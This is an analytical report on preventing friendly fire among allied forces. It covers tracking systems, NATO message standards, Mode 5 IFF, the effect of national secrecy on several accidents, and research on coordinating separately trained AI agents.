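Friendly fire caused 35 of 148 US battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or about 24 per cent. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001) gives the same share. A preliminary analysis of March and April 2003 attributed about 11 per cent of 115 deaths, or roughly 13, to friendly fire. AFCEA reported that, based on the information gathered by then, no unit with the tracker had been involved in a friendly fire incident.

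Route Fifty's *Apps don't avert friendly fire errors* (2003) reports a different view from the commander of Marine forces in the Atlantic, who said friendly fire had plagued the Marines in Iraq despite the new tracking software. Both accounts could be true, since so few vehicles had the software. If one vehicle in twenty carried a tracker, friendly fire hit ten vehicles at random, and trackers made no difference, the probability that none of the ten had a tracker would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Commanders also tended to put the trackers in headquarters vehicles, which may have been less exposed than the rest.

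The totals depend on very few incidents. On 23 March 2003, near Nasiriyah, a Marine air controller who wrongly believed his unit was the farthest north called in two A-10s against another Marine company. Gebara counts ten dead. If the preliminary figure of about 13 includes them, this one attack caused most of the friendly fire deaths, and without it friendly fire's share of deaths would have been 3 per cent. If the analysts instead attributed those ten deaths to the enemy, correcting the mistake would raise the share to 20 per cent, not far below the figure for 1991.

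By 2003, vehicles had also gained thermal panels, and soldiers wore reflective tape that showed up in night-vision goggles. The commander of US Joint Forces Command told Congress that air and ground forces had worked together much more closely than in 1991, with fewer incidents, but he listed preventing friendly fire among the capabilities that had fallen short. *Air-to-Ground Fratricide Reduction Technology*, a study by an officer named Larkin, found no significant improvement after 1991 in how aircrews identified ground targets. Since aircrews had no tracker data, any benefit from the trackers in 2003 must have come mostly from troops on the ground not shooting at each other. A Pentagon analysis of training and combat in the 1990s attributed about 90 per cent of all friendly fire to ground troops shooting at each other.

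To isolate the tracker's effect, researchers would have to compare how often equipped and unequipped units came under friendly fire in similar encounters. The Office of Force Transformation was well placed to try, but it left friendly fire out of its study because the public data was unreliable, other data was classified and some investigations were still open. The fall from 24 to 11 per cent therefore does not show that the tracker prevented any attacks, though it may well have prevented some. The controller near Nasiriyah, for instance, was wrong about where friendly units were, which is information the tracker displays.

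### Connecting one country's tracker to another's

Allies can share positions by buying the same tracker or by building gateways that translate between different ones. Gebara favoured sending ground positions to cockpits over Link 16, the data link that many NATO aircraft already had or were due to receive. In October 2004 a US test programme used this method to show Marine positions on displays in F-15E and F/A-18 aircraft. An adviser to a separate Air Force experiment warned that software would have to filter the data first, or pilots would see nothing but dots. Gebara also pointed out that the link helps only aircraft that have it, and American installation was already at least two years behind schedule.

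The Bold Quest trials brought allies into such tests. In September 2007, nine countries spent two weeks at bases in California and Nevada trying 16 identification technologies, mostly for air attacks on ground targets. Some, such as a radio query for ground vehicles, needed a reply from the target, while others produced a laser or radar image of it. John Miller, who ran the trials for Joint Forces Command, told Defense One that the participants now understood how to identify a target but had only begun to share the result over a network quickly enough for others to use. He blamed technical and policy barriers between nations.

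The vehicle query system had already been delayed for years despite an agreed design. NATO issued a standard for it in 2000, and a device built to that standard passed tests in 2001. The allies deferred the system in 2003, when the Pentagon proposed assessing alternatives, and by 2007 the British government did not expect to have it until early in the next decade.

The allies in Afghanistan built a gateway that passed American ground positions to allied command posts and vehicle trackers, and allied positions to American systems. Landmann (2013) describes it in *CTSF Critical Link in the Development of NATO Software*. It was the force tracking system of the International Security Assistance Force, the NATO-led mission there, and part of the coalition's shared Afghan Mission Network. A US Army laboratory tested it with a NATO agency in The Hague and with British and German laboratories. The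 gateway was the most direct answer to the problem of 2003, because each country could keep its own equipment. But the test took place in the twelfth year of the war, and Landmann gives no figures for delay, coverage or friendly fire.

A gateway needs an agreed message format. NATO's first format, NATO Friendly Force Information (NFFI), came into use without ratification. According to the defence software company Systematic, the Friendly Force Information (FFI) message replaced it under STANAG 5527, a standardisation agreement. NATO's *Friendly Force Tracking Systems (FFTS) Interoperability* (2017) lists the agreement's aims, which include better awareness of the land battle and a lower risk of fratricide. The technical rules are in ADatP-36, a 170-page document with the same title and date, which also explains how to convert FFI messages into NFFI. NATO has restricted the 2021 edition of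 ADatP-36. The second edition of the agreement is NATO's *Friendly Force Tracking Systems (FFTS) Interoperability* (2025).

ADatP-36 does not cover the link between a vehicle's tracker and its own country's gateway. That makes the standard easier to adopt, because no country has to replace its radios. It also means that one ally's positions can be ten seconds old when they reach the gateway and another's five minutes old, even though both allies send valid messages.

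### What a track message contains

Bedrock's *NFFI — STANAG 5527*, documentation for mapping software, lists the fields of an NFFI track. The description is the developer's, not NATO's, and it applies the number STANAG 5527 to NFFI, the older format.

| Field | What it contains | What the receiver still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The originating system and a local number | Whether another system is reporting the same vehicle |
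| Position | Latitude, longitude and altitude | Where the vehicle is now |
| Time | When the sender observed the position | Whether the two clocks agree |
| Symbol code | The kind of unit, for drawing it on a map | What the unit is there to do |
| Speed and course | Its motion at that time | Whether it will turn or stop |
| Source | The system that sent the track | How that system makes mistakes |
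| Reliability | An indicator of confidence | How the sender worked it out |
| Comment | Free text | Whether its software can interpret the text |

The receiver can use the time field to calculate a report's age and draw a circle of possible error around the symbol. Reliability is harder to use, for the same reason that the two munitions' levels of certainty were hard to compare.

No field gives the unit's route, destination or next action, and speed and course are a poor substitute. Suppose a five-minute-old report has a vehicle driving north at 40 kilometres an hour, and the receiving system moves the symbol 3.3 kilometres north to allow for the delay. If the vehicle kept going, the corrected position is right. If it stopped just after reporting, the correction has introduced an error of 3.3 kilometres. If it turned back, the corrected position is 6.7 kilometres out, twice as far as the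 reported one. The AWACS computer in 1994 extrapolated the Black Hawks' track in the same way. To choose between the reported and corrected positions, the receiver needs to know where the vehicle was going. Bedrock mentions a later version of the format that adds engagement status, which may show that a unit is fighting but not where it will go afterwards.

Users of the American tracker also sent their intentions, in messages separate from the position reports. The US 3rd Infantry Division used these messages to distribute orders and map drawings during the advance on Baghdad. British troops had the same equipment but had instructions to use messaging only in an emergency, partly because of worries about security and radio emissions. The tracker therefore gave them little more than positions.

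At a bridge over the Euphrates, one American brigade was to secure the crossing, and a second was to arrive about four hours later and break out from it. The two were out of radio range of each other, but the first brigade worked out from the symbols on its map that parts of the second were up to 18 hours behind, so it took up a hasty defence and waited. The symbols were useful because both brigades already knew the plan, and an ally who saw only the symbols could not have known that anyone was late.

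### Mode 5: one standard, several builders

The encrypted IFF standard Mode 5 is a useful comparison because it does query the object in the sights, and several organisations built equipment for it separately. According to DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2014, the Navy had the only formal acquisition programme of its kind. The Army and Marine Corps bought the Navy's transponders, but the Army also developed its own interrogator for air defence, and the Air Force developed its own transponders and interrogators.

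Separate development adds to the work of testing because each interrogator design has to be tested with each transponder design. Ten interrogator designs and ten transponder designs make a hundred pairs, and new software in one interrogator means retesting ten of them. No joint programme existed to run these tests. American and European equipment was tested together in 2013 off the US east coast, during a Bold Quest event.

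Mode 5 largely worked over the radio link itself. Twelve entries on DOT&E's list of interoperable equipment covered fighters, helicopters, patrol aircraft and ground radars from all four services. Most of the problems the event exposed arose where Mode 5 had to work with other systems. Patriot and Aegis could not make full use of the last query before firing. Some command systems could not pass a Mode 5 identification over Link 16 because the services had not all installed the same edition of Link 16's message standard. Analysts had to reconstruct the missing track data afterwards by a slow and complicated method. An error in a manual's start-up procedure kept Aegis offline, and the Navy then corrected it.

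Two countries could therefore build fully compatible radios and still find that a friendly reply does not reach the crew about to fire. Testing the radios alone would not reveal this failure. DOT&E recommended that the services test Mode 5 with Link 16 and allied equipment, and that every platform absent in 2013 take part in a later joint event. It also required Patriot and Aegis to return.

DOT&E expected the next joint test in fiscal 2017 or 2018 and a declaration of full capability in fiscal 2020. Installing equipment on time would not prove that the faults in the two missile systems had been fixed. The details of those faults are in a classified assessment, so outsiders cannot check what a successful fix would involve.

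### Identity and position, but not intention or rules

The systems built between 2002 and 2017 cover the first two parts of common state unevenly and barely address the other two.

| Part of common state | Blue-force tracker | NATO track message | Mode 5 IFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Friendly units with a working set | Friendly units that a nation reports | A target that replies correctly |
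| Position | Seconds to minutes old | As old as the national system makes it | Optional in the reply |
| Intention | Only in orders and drawings that people send | No field except free text | None |
| Rules in force | Only if people send them | No field except free text | None |

Allied systems shared identity and position first because these were easier to share than intentions or rules of engagement. A GPS receiver measures position automatically, and a vehicle's nationality does not change during a mission. Intentions change from minute to minute, and a commander may not have put them into words. Rules of engagement are written down, but a machine could compare two countries' rules only if someone had first expressed both in the same terms.

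How much the gap matters depends on how closely the allies work together. *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025) describes the alliance's scale, which runs from 0 (not interoperable) to 3 (fully integrated). At level 1, "deconflicted", forces pursue a common goal in the same area with limited interaction. The British and American divisions in Iraq were close to this level for most of the invasion. They could manage with a few dozen shared symbols because a boundary separated the areas where they fought. Deni and colleagues argue that this level is sometimes enough, for example in disaster relief.

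Deni and colleagues assume that NATO's multinational battlegroups on its eastern flank, which combine units from different countries in a single formation, need level 3 interoperability for command, communications, intelligence, fires and supply. They also found that NATO has no common way to measure whether its forces have reached that level. Britain developed an assessment tool but stopped work on it for lack of resources. The US Army has its own tool, in which trained observers answer set questions about an exercise and a spreadsheet turns the answers into scores.

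## What allies keep secret from each other, and the accidents that followed, 2003 to 2026

A shared message format lets allied countries' systems exchange unit positions, but each government must first agree to release them. Governments withhold some positions, much of their raw sensor data and parts of their accident reports even from their closest allies. Human crews made the decisions in the accidents involving this secrecy, so those accidents are evidence about learned AI only by analogy. The main studies of secrecy and allied AI draw on older cases and on how the technology works, not on accidents involving AI.

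### How a track gets its marking and passes a guard

The owner of classified information gives it a classification, such as "secret", which determines how strictly people must protect it, and a release marking, which lists the countries or organisations that may receive it. A radar produces too many tracks for an officer to mark each one, so software usually applies a marking set in advance for that sensor or mission.

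When a command post merges several reports into one track, the track normally takes the strictest security marking among them. Suppose every ally is allowed to see a radar track of an unknown aircraft, and an analyst then identifies the aircraft from a secret radio intercept. The updated track takes the intercept's marking, so some allies may lose access to it or keep only the old version without the identification.

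A guard is a device that connects two networks and enforces the markings. In a typical design, it reads the marking on each message, checks whether the receiving network may hold that information, and deletes any field that is not on an approved list. It may also round a position or remove the name of a sensor. If it cannot determine whether to release a message, it holds the message for a human reviewer. This requires markings that software can read. *Confidentiality Metadata-Based Access Control & Federated Mission Networking* (Kille, 2026) applies this approach to networks that several countries join together for a mission. Kille runs a company that sells such software and edits a NATO communications standard.

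The guards would remain even if allies moved to shared cloud storage. In *Technology and Trust*, Posey and Stenzel (2024) expect some data in an allied cloud to pass through "gates" because of national caveats, the restrictions a government places on its own contribution. The two officers, one American and one German, accept that withholding such data makes operations less effective.

NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), the headquarters that runs the alliance's interoperability tests, notes that one ally's detection of an aircraft may have to pass through several national and NATO systems before it appears in the common picture. Each step takes time. This example uses invented delays for a drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour.

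| Step | Delay | Distance the drone flies |
|---|---|---|
| The home system forms and marks the track | 2 seconds | 170 m |
| An automatic guard checks it | 1 second | 80 m |
| A gateway converts the format | 3 seconds | 250 m |
| A coalition command post merges it with other tracks | 4 seconds | 330 m |
| A person reviews it, if the guard cannot decide | 10 minutes | 50 km |

The four automatic steps together add about 800 metres of error to a track's position, which a receiver can allow for. After a ten-minute review, the track is useless for deciding whether to fire.

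The loss of detail can be harder to notice. Suppose two countries forward the same radar aircraft's report on an object, and each country's guard removes the name of the source. Before the report, the object is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, and the report is nine times as likely if the object is hostile. Counted once, the report raises the probability that the object is hostile to 0.9. A receiver that treats the two copies as independent reports multiplies 9 by 9, giving odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 0.99. Only the source's name would have exposed the duplication, so without it the receiver can't avoid the kind of false confirmation that misled the Patriot crews near Karbala.

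If a guard blocks a track altogether, the receiver sees empty sky where there is in fact an aircraft. A notice that a track had been withheld would prevent that mistake, but would also reveal roughly where the secret aircraft was.

### Federated Mission Networking in 2026

Federated Mission Networking (FMN) is NATO's programme of common specifications for connecting national networks during an operation. It grew out of the Afghan Mission Network, where the coalition began replacing "need to know" with "need to share" in 2010. NATO's governing council approved the programme on 30 January 2015, according to a factsheet from NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023). The aim is for forces to be able to work together from "Day Zero" of an operation, instead of building a new network after they arrive.

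NATO's Military Committee sets the direction of Federated Mission Networking (FMN), the members maintain the specifications, and the commander of each mission is responsible for that mission's network. Each country keeps its own systems and connects them under the common rules. Posey and Stenzel see this as a way for countries to coordinate without giving up their independence. Under this arrangement, FMN standardises how a country shares a track but lets each country decide whether to share it.

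Members adopt the specifications in numbered versions called spirals. In November 2025 they approved Spiral 6, which has more than 400 standards and which they aim to put into use by 2030. It extends the specifications towards the tactical level, closer to the vehicles and weapons that need the data soonest. Forces in the field use older versions. An official on the US Joint Staff told AFCEA that forces were using the second or third spiral when operations in support of Ukraine began. A NATO document on deployable communications (2025) lists failure to meet FMN specifications as a shortfall that reduces the alliance's ability to command the forces assigned to it.

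In 2026 NATO's annual interoperability exercise brought more than 4,000 people from 46 countries to Bydgoszcz, Poland, where they ran over 30,000 tests. Allied Command Transformation reports that some systems worked as intended and others revealed problems, but it gives no pass rate. In April 2026, about 700 people in 14 allied countries took part in the fourth expansion of a mission network built for collective defence, according to the alliance's communications agency, NCIA (2026). NATO is still enlarging this working network, but there is no published figure for how long a friendly track takes to cross it.

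The United States' own military networks are fragmented. In AFCEA's *A New Vision for Mission Partner Networking* (2026), an Army officer counts eleven secret networks on Oahu, Hawaii, along with five versions of a network for sharing with partners. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who directs the Pentagon's network agency, expects the next coalition's membership to be unknown in advance and to change during the fighting. If so, the lists that guards check would have to change with it. The agency is replacing separate coalition networks with a common one that controls access to each piece of data, starting with the information used to direct artillery and missiles in the Pacific. NATO has a similar goal, an alliance-wide cloud by 2030, according to a US adviser quoted in AFCEA's *NATO and EDA Eye 2030 Deadline for Cloud, AI and Emerging Technology* (2026).

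### The case for secrecy

A unit's position often reveals its purpose. A tanker aircraft circling off a coast suggests that other aircraft will soon need fuel there, and a week of positions can show a routine that an enemy can exploit. Revealing a position is most dangerous for submarines that carry nuclear missiles, because they deter an attack only if nobody can find and sink them first. Accidents between allies are rare, but a rival may be looking for those submarines every day.

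Trusting an ally's government is not enough, because someone may have penetrated its networks. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that US officials hesitated to share intelligence with South Vietnam for fear that communist sympathisers in its forces would pass it on. He expects rivals to attack whichever ally protects its data worst. If each country holding a secret has an independent probability q of losing it in a given year, then with n countries

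probability of at least one loss = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each country is assumed to have a 2 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is 4 per cent for two countries and 48 per cent for all 32 members of NATO. That is a strong argument against telling the whole alliance, but a much weaker one against telling only the ally whose vessels use the same water.

Shared codes create a similar problem. An enemy who captures a working IFF set can pass as friendly until the key changes, and each additional ally with the key adds sets that could be captured. Changing keys more often shortens the time an enemy can use a captured set, but an ally that misses a change will no longer be identified as friendly.

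Sensor data also reveals what a sensor can do. If a radar's logs show that it repeatedly first detects small drones at 40 kilometres, anyone who reads them learns how close such a drone can fly unseen. Governments have traditionally avoided this by sharing finished intelligence, which is reports that give conclusions without technical details. Lin-Greenberg argues that AI undermines this compromise. Training and running a classifier can require large quantities of raw images and signals, including technical details that expose the strengths and weaknesses of the equipment that collected them.

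An ally may also use shared data for its own ends. Lin-Greenberg gives the example of Turkey, which may have used intelligence shared for the campaign against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria. Shared data can also harm the allies who receive it, because a rival who alters one ally's images can corrupt every classifier trained on them. In an experiment he cites, researchers used altered training data to make software mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

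Lin-Greenberg bases his argument on alliance politics and the technical needs of AI, and he describes no allied AI system that failed for lack of shared data. His argument is strongest on training data, which allies would need in large amounts. Two finished systems may need far less data to avoid attacking each other.

### Two missile submarines in the same water

On the night of 3 February 2009, the British submarine HMS Vanguard and the French submarine Le Triomphant collided underwater in the Atlantic. Both were designed to carry 16 nuclear missiles. Nobody among the roughly 250 crew members was hurt. The collision destroyed the French boat's sonar dome and left dents and scrapes on the British one, according to Milmo (2009), in *So, Admiral, what have you got to say about the nuclear submarine crash?*

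When a French and a British nuclear submarine collided in 2009, neither crew knew what it had hit. In AFP's *Nuclear subs didn't know they'd hit each other* (2009), the French defence minister, Hervé Morin, recounts that the French commander surfaced, reported hitting what he thought was a container and headed for Brest. The French ministry publicly gave the same explanation on 6 February. The Tech's *France and Britain Disclose Collision of 2 Submarines* (2009) reports that French officials learned what had happened only by asking other navies. The two governments confirmed the collision on 16 February, after a British newspaper had reported it.

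Press reports differ on whether the two navies had exchanged patrol areas. Milmo writes that NATO allies routinely share submarine deployments at a top-secret level and that France was understood to take part. But French naval officers told AFP that they coordinated only attack submarines with allies and never exchanged information about missile submarines. A NATO spokesman confirmed that the alliance had no role in managing the movements of missile submarines. The Tech reports that the alliance's agreements on submarine positions excluded submarines carrying nuclear missiles. These reports can all be true if the arrangement Milmo describes covered only attack submarines.

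Both governments already knew of the risk. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the Royal Navy's submarines in 1984, recalled that his French counterpart had proposed sharing information about missile submarine patrols to avoid such an accident, but they reached no agreement. A French defence minister said in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) that coordinating the patrols was complicated because the British fleet belonged to NATO's military structure and France had left it.

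Experts described the collision as a million-to-one event. They had the size of the ocean in mind, but Milmo points out that missile submarines tend to gather in the same deep, quiet areas within range of their targets. An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each country always has one boat on patrol. They move at 2 metres a second relative to each other, collide if they pass within a strip 150 metres wide, and are at overlapping depths a tenth of the time. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so

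expected collisions per year = (2 × 150 × 31,500,000) / area in square metres × 1/10

| Area in which both boats patrol | Expected collisions | Probability over 38 years |
|---|---|---|
| The whole North Atlantic, 41 million km² | One in 43,000 years | 0.1% |
| A shared patrol area of 400,000 km² | One in 420 years | 9% |

France had operated missile submarines for 38 years when its submarine Le Triomphant and Britain's HMS Vanguard collided in 2009. If the two boats used the same patrol area, their collision was unlucky but not extraordinary.

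The submarines also could not rely on detecting each other. On patrol, such boats listen instead of sending out sonar pulses, which would give them away, and Morin boasted that they made less noise than a shrimp. Better stealth made prior agreement more necessary because it removed the last chance to avoid a collision. Separately built drones that hide their emissions from an enemy will have the same problem.

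The two navies could have divided the area between them and kept each submarine's position within its half secret. A rival that stole the agreement would still have had to search 200,000 square kilometres for each boat. Dividing the water by depth instead would have left the rival the whole area to search, but it would have limited how far the submarines could change depth to hide behind layers of warmer or colder water. Sharing exact positions would have been a poor remedy, because NATO headquarters is prone to leaks, according to AFP, and even a secure message can reach a submarine late.

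After the collision, Morin told reporters that one solution would be to think about patrol zones, according to SHINE. The nuclear weapons analyst Hans Kristensen, quoted in Ploughshares' *Secrecy may have caused nuclear-sub collision*, similarly concluded that the two allies needed to talk more. An unnamed source in Naval News' *UK and France pledge coordinated nuclear deterrent* says the two countries have since been discussing operating areas to keep their boats apart.

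Official policy has moved in the same direction. In July 2025 the two countries signed the Northwood Declaration, which describes their nuclear forces as independent but open to coordination, as quoted in CSIS's *Northwood Declaration*. The declaration created a steering group whose remit includes the deployment of submarine patrols, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre. Pollard (2026), a British minister, confirmed in *France*, a written answer to Parliament, that the cooperation covers nuclear operations. None of these statements mentions patrol zones, so the only evidence that the two countries actually divided the water comes from one anonymous source. If that source is right, the two governments found that they could safely share some information about where their submarines patrol, despite unusually strong reasons for secrecy.

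### The frigate Hessen and an unclaimed drone

In late February 2024, the German frigate Hessen was protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea as part of the European Union's Operation Aspides. It fired two missiles at a drone that turned out to be an American MQ-9 Reaper. Both missiles failed and fell into the sea. The German defence ministry said that the crew could not identify the drone and that none of the allies they asked had claimed it. The Reaper was reportedly on a US counter-terrorism mission, separate from both the European and US-led operations protecting ships there, and was not sending an identification signal.

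No ally claimed the drone, perhaps because the officers who were asked didn't know about the flight, because they lacked permission to disclose it, or because the question reached the right officer too late. Secrecy would explain a lack of permission and could explain a lack of knowledge, but a late question would be an ordinary delay. The Hessen incident is therefore weaker evidence than the submarine collision that secrecy causes accidents, because both navies in the collision had deliberately kept their patrols secret.

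The case does show how secret flights reduce the value of asking. Let s be the probability that nobody claims a drone that is in fact friendly, and suppose that the drone is equally likely to be friendly or hostile before anyone asks. A hostile drone always goes unclaimed. Then

probability that an unclaimed drone is hostile = 1 / (1 + s)

Suppose hostile and friendly drones are equally common. If allies fail to claim one friendly drone in twenty, the probability that an unclaimed drone is hostile is 0.95. If they fail to claim half of them, it is 0.67. A crew that required 0.9 before firing would attack in the first case and hold fire in the second. To choose correctly, the crew must know what share of friendly drones go unclaimed, but governments that keep certain flights secret are unlikely to tell allies how many there are.

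The reply "do not fire at that drone" would have been enough to protect the Reaper, without naming its owner or mission. It would have disclosed little, because the frigate Hessen was already tracking the drone. But someone with access to every secret flight in the area would have had to answer within minutes, and the crew would have needed a way to authenticate the answer, since an enemy could forge one to protect its own drones. A general order to spare unidentified drones would have been dangerous because Yemen's Houthi forces were also launching drones, two of which the Hessen shot down within about a day of the incident.

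### Late reports and a withheld video

Secrecy can also keep an ally from finding out why an accident happened. On 28 March 2003, two American A-10 aircraft attacked British armoured vehicles near Basra in Iraq and killed Lance Corporal of Horse Matty Hull. The vehicles had orange panels to mark them as friendly, but the pilots mistook them for rockets. The pilots had asked whether any friendly forces were in the area, and a controller had told them there were none.

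Almost four years later, a British coroner had to adjourn the inquest into Hull's death because the United States had not allowed him to use the cockpit video in court. Within days the newspaper The Sun published the video, and the United States then agreed to its use. In March 2007 the coroner ruled that Hull had been unlawfully killed. A government can have good reasons to withhold such a recording, since it may show how well an aircraft's sensors work. But once the video had leaked, refusing the coroner protected little. He mainly needed the pilots' conversation, in which they talked themselves out of recognising the panels.

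The Public Accounts Committee, the British parliament's spending watchdog, examined how long the defence ministry took to investigate friendly-fire deaths in the invasion. Its *Twenty-First Report*, published in 2007, compares the length of four inquiries with the ministry's 14-week target.

| Incident in March 2003 | Months to complete the inquiry | Further months to publish it | Delay involving the United States |
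|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot shoots down an RAF Tornado | 12 | 2 | Technical data in an incompatible format |
| One British tank fires on another | 28 | 4 | None listed |
| A-10 attack that killed Hull | 14 | 20 | Waiting for the US report, then for its declassification |
| Attack on a British landing craft | 8 | 26 | None listed |

British officials spent much of those 20 months trying to persuade the United States to declassify its report on the A-10 attack. The United States released a heavily redacted version in September 2005. But allied secrecy did not cause most of the other delays. The tank inquiry needed a special building because of depleted uranium dust, and the landing craft report was delayed for 26 months because the Royal Navy did not know it had to publish the report. The Tornado data had a compatibility problem, which can prevent an ally from reading even a fully released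 file.

Late publication matters less if investigators tell the relevant engineers privately, but an allied engineer without access to the classified Defense Science Board report on the Patriot has only its short public summary. Restrictions can also hamper public discussion of new accidents. After friendly fire brought down three US F-15s over Kuwait on 1 March 2026, Jason Martin, who oversees purchasing at the Pentagon's network agency, told a conference that the details were classified and "we have to assume there was a communication problem". If that assumption is wrong, a better network may not fix the cause.

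### What allied AI systems would have to disclose

Two separately built AI systems can avoid some conflicts if their owners give each one its own area to operate in. For the systems to work closely together, their makers need to know how each one behaves, but any fact that would help a partner could also help an enemy.

| What a partner needs | Why it needs it | What blocks disclosure |
|---|---|---|
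| Operating limits | To know in what weather, light or jamming to stop relying on the system | An enemy could attack in those conditions |
| Confidence thresholds | To predict when the system will fire, hold or ask a human | An enemy could disguise a target just enough to stay below the threshold |
| Rules for yielding | To know which system will turn, wait or give up a target | An enemy could imitate a friend to make the system give way |
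| Test results | To judge how far to trust its labels | Results expose weaknesses, contractors' data and the quality of secret sensors |

Operating limits and test results are probably the hardest information for allies to release, because an enemy could use it too. If a munition misidentifies vehicles in heavy rain, an ally's commander should keep it away from friendly troops when it rains, but an enemy who knew this could exploit it by moving his tanks then. A partner told only that the munition is 95 per cent accurate overall will not know about the rain. To combine two systems' labels, allies need the more sensitive detail, including whether both systems make errors in the same conditions.

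A government may not be free to share these results. *The Path of Least Resistance* (Konaev and Chahal, 2021), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that contractors keep much sensor and weapon data proprietary. Lin-Greenberg adds that the US military must get firms to "unlock" such data before its own analysts can use it. The data that governments do own is often stored on separate networks in different formats. To share it, an ally would have to find it, clear it for release, move it off a classified network and convert it.

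Konaev and Chahal suggest that allies begin with logistics, such as predicting when equipment will need repair. Mistakes there do less harm than mistakes with weapons, and commercial software already does similar work. They also point to cryptographic methods that would let allies pool data without exposing it. Logistics projects could produce common data formats and experience of working together, but not thresholds or rules for yielding, because forecasting demand for spare parts doesn't involve deciding whether to fire on an ally's drone.

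Later work has shifted towards data standards, but what governments will release remains unsettled. Posey and Stenzel want NATO to set common formats and units of measurement for AI, because a model trained on inconsistent data may give badly wrong results. Jenniffer Minks, the Joint Staff official who works with the 43 members of FMN, told AFCEA in 2026 that data sovereignty, a country's control over its own data, was "a big deal" in their discussions. A common format will let another country read a confidence score, but the score's meaning still depends on tests that the owner may keep secret.

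Disclosure before a mission matters more as decisions get faster. Lin-Greenberg describes a US demonstration in which an AI-assisted network handed off tracking of a simulated enemy ship from one sensor to another, then chose a destroyer to attack it, much faster than people could have done alone. He worries mainly that allied leaders would have too little time to consult. Officers who decide what to release to allies would also have too little time, because their review could take longer than the attack.

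Even full disclosure would not guarantee trust. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 13 per cent of respondents in Japan, 25 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Turkey trusted AI. The survey covered the general public, so it is a poor guide to how commanders would treat a particular system. But two commanders who read the same test report could set different thresholds for relying on the system.

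Rules for yielding are the easiest thing for allies to disclose, because they can be useful without referring to sensors or training data. Ships already avoid collisions by following published international rules, which enemies can also read. A rule that the drone on the left gives way, or that the lower of two drones descends, reveals almost nothing about how either drone finds a target. An enemy could exploit such a rule by flying at a drone to make it turn, so the owner might want the rule to apply only to aircraft that have identified themselves as friendly. That condition again requires shared keys, but the rule itself can stay public.

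## Experiments with AI agents trained or built apart, 2010 to 2026

Allies could easily publish rules for yielding, but separately built systems will also meet in situations that no published rule covers. Since 2010, computer scientists have studied how well AI agents work with partners they did not train with. These experiments provide direct evidence about learned AI, which the accident investigations do not. But they were run in card games, simulated roads and office software, and the agents often had more in common than two allies' weapons would.

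### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged AI researchers to build an agent that could join unknown teammates on a task they could all contribute to. They called this ad hoc teamwork. One of their examples is a group of rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake from different parts of the world, perhaps without a shared communication protocol or world model. Another is a footballer who joins a casual game abroad without speaking the language.

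They also proposed a test in which the tester draws a team known to be competent, replaces a random member with the new agent and records the team's score. After many rounds with different teams and tasks, the tester compares the total with that of a rival agent put in the same places. The test scores a single agent because its builder cannot change the teammates, just as an ally cannot change a partner's drones.

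An agent in an ad hoc team can learn about its teammates as it works, like a footballer who notices that the team has no goalkeeper and goes in goal. In zero-shot coordination, agents have no time for this, and each must act on a strategy fixed in training. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) consider several designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, who cannot agree on what their agents will do in each situation but can agree on a training method. They ask which method the designers should all use.

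Two loitering munitions with failing batteries have little time to learn about each other, so their situation is close to zero-shot coordination. Patrol drones that share a sector for weeks do have that time, as an ad hoc team does.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues explain the difficulty with a game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

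An agent that trains with a copy of itself learns that any of the nine full-value levers earns 1, and it settles on one of them, say the fourth. An agent in another laboratory settles on the seventh. Each scores a perfect 1 in self-play, with the partner it trained with. In cross-play, with a partner from a separate training run, they match only by luck:

average for two agents that settled separately on full-value levers = 1/9 × 1 = 0.11

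average for two agents that both choose the distinct lever = 0.9

The lower-reward lever is the better choice because it is the only one both agents can single out without having trained together. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never choose it, since it always scores worse in training.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, changes what the agent maximises. Let J be the expected score, π₁ and π₂ the two players' strategies, and φ a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping the fourth and seventh levers.

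Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂)

Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every such φ

During training, the computer shuffles the nine equivalent levers separately for each player. An agent that always pulls the fourth lever therefore matches its partner only one time in nine and earns 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever stays in place because no other lever pays the same, so the agent learns to pull it.

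Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. But the result depends on both using it. An agent that chooses the 0.9 lever scores nothing with a partner that settled on the fourth lever. The designers must also know the game's symmetries in advance. The method cannot help if all the options are alike, so with ten identical levers, agents that have not trained together can expect a score of only 0.1.

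*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes an additional signal for coordinating separately trained agents: each can read where the other is directing its attention. Two agents that must pick the same card without talking use this signal to converge on one. Armed drones that hide their emissions and fly out of sight of each other would not have this signal.

### Hanabi scores, 2020 to 2026

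Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint from a limited supply. A hint points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The players try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and three wrong plays end the game.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve two-player agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three runs of each design. They then paired agents trained with the same method.

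| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a leading method in 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One laboratory had trained all the agents in the top row with the same method. They were nearly perfect with their training partners but almost useless with each other, because they had invented private codes. For example, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and a partner from outside its training read it as "play your second card". Every hint was true and arrived intact, so a better message format would not have helped.

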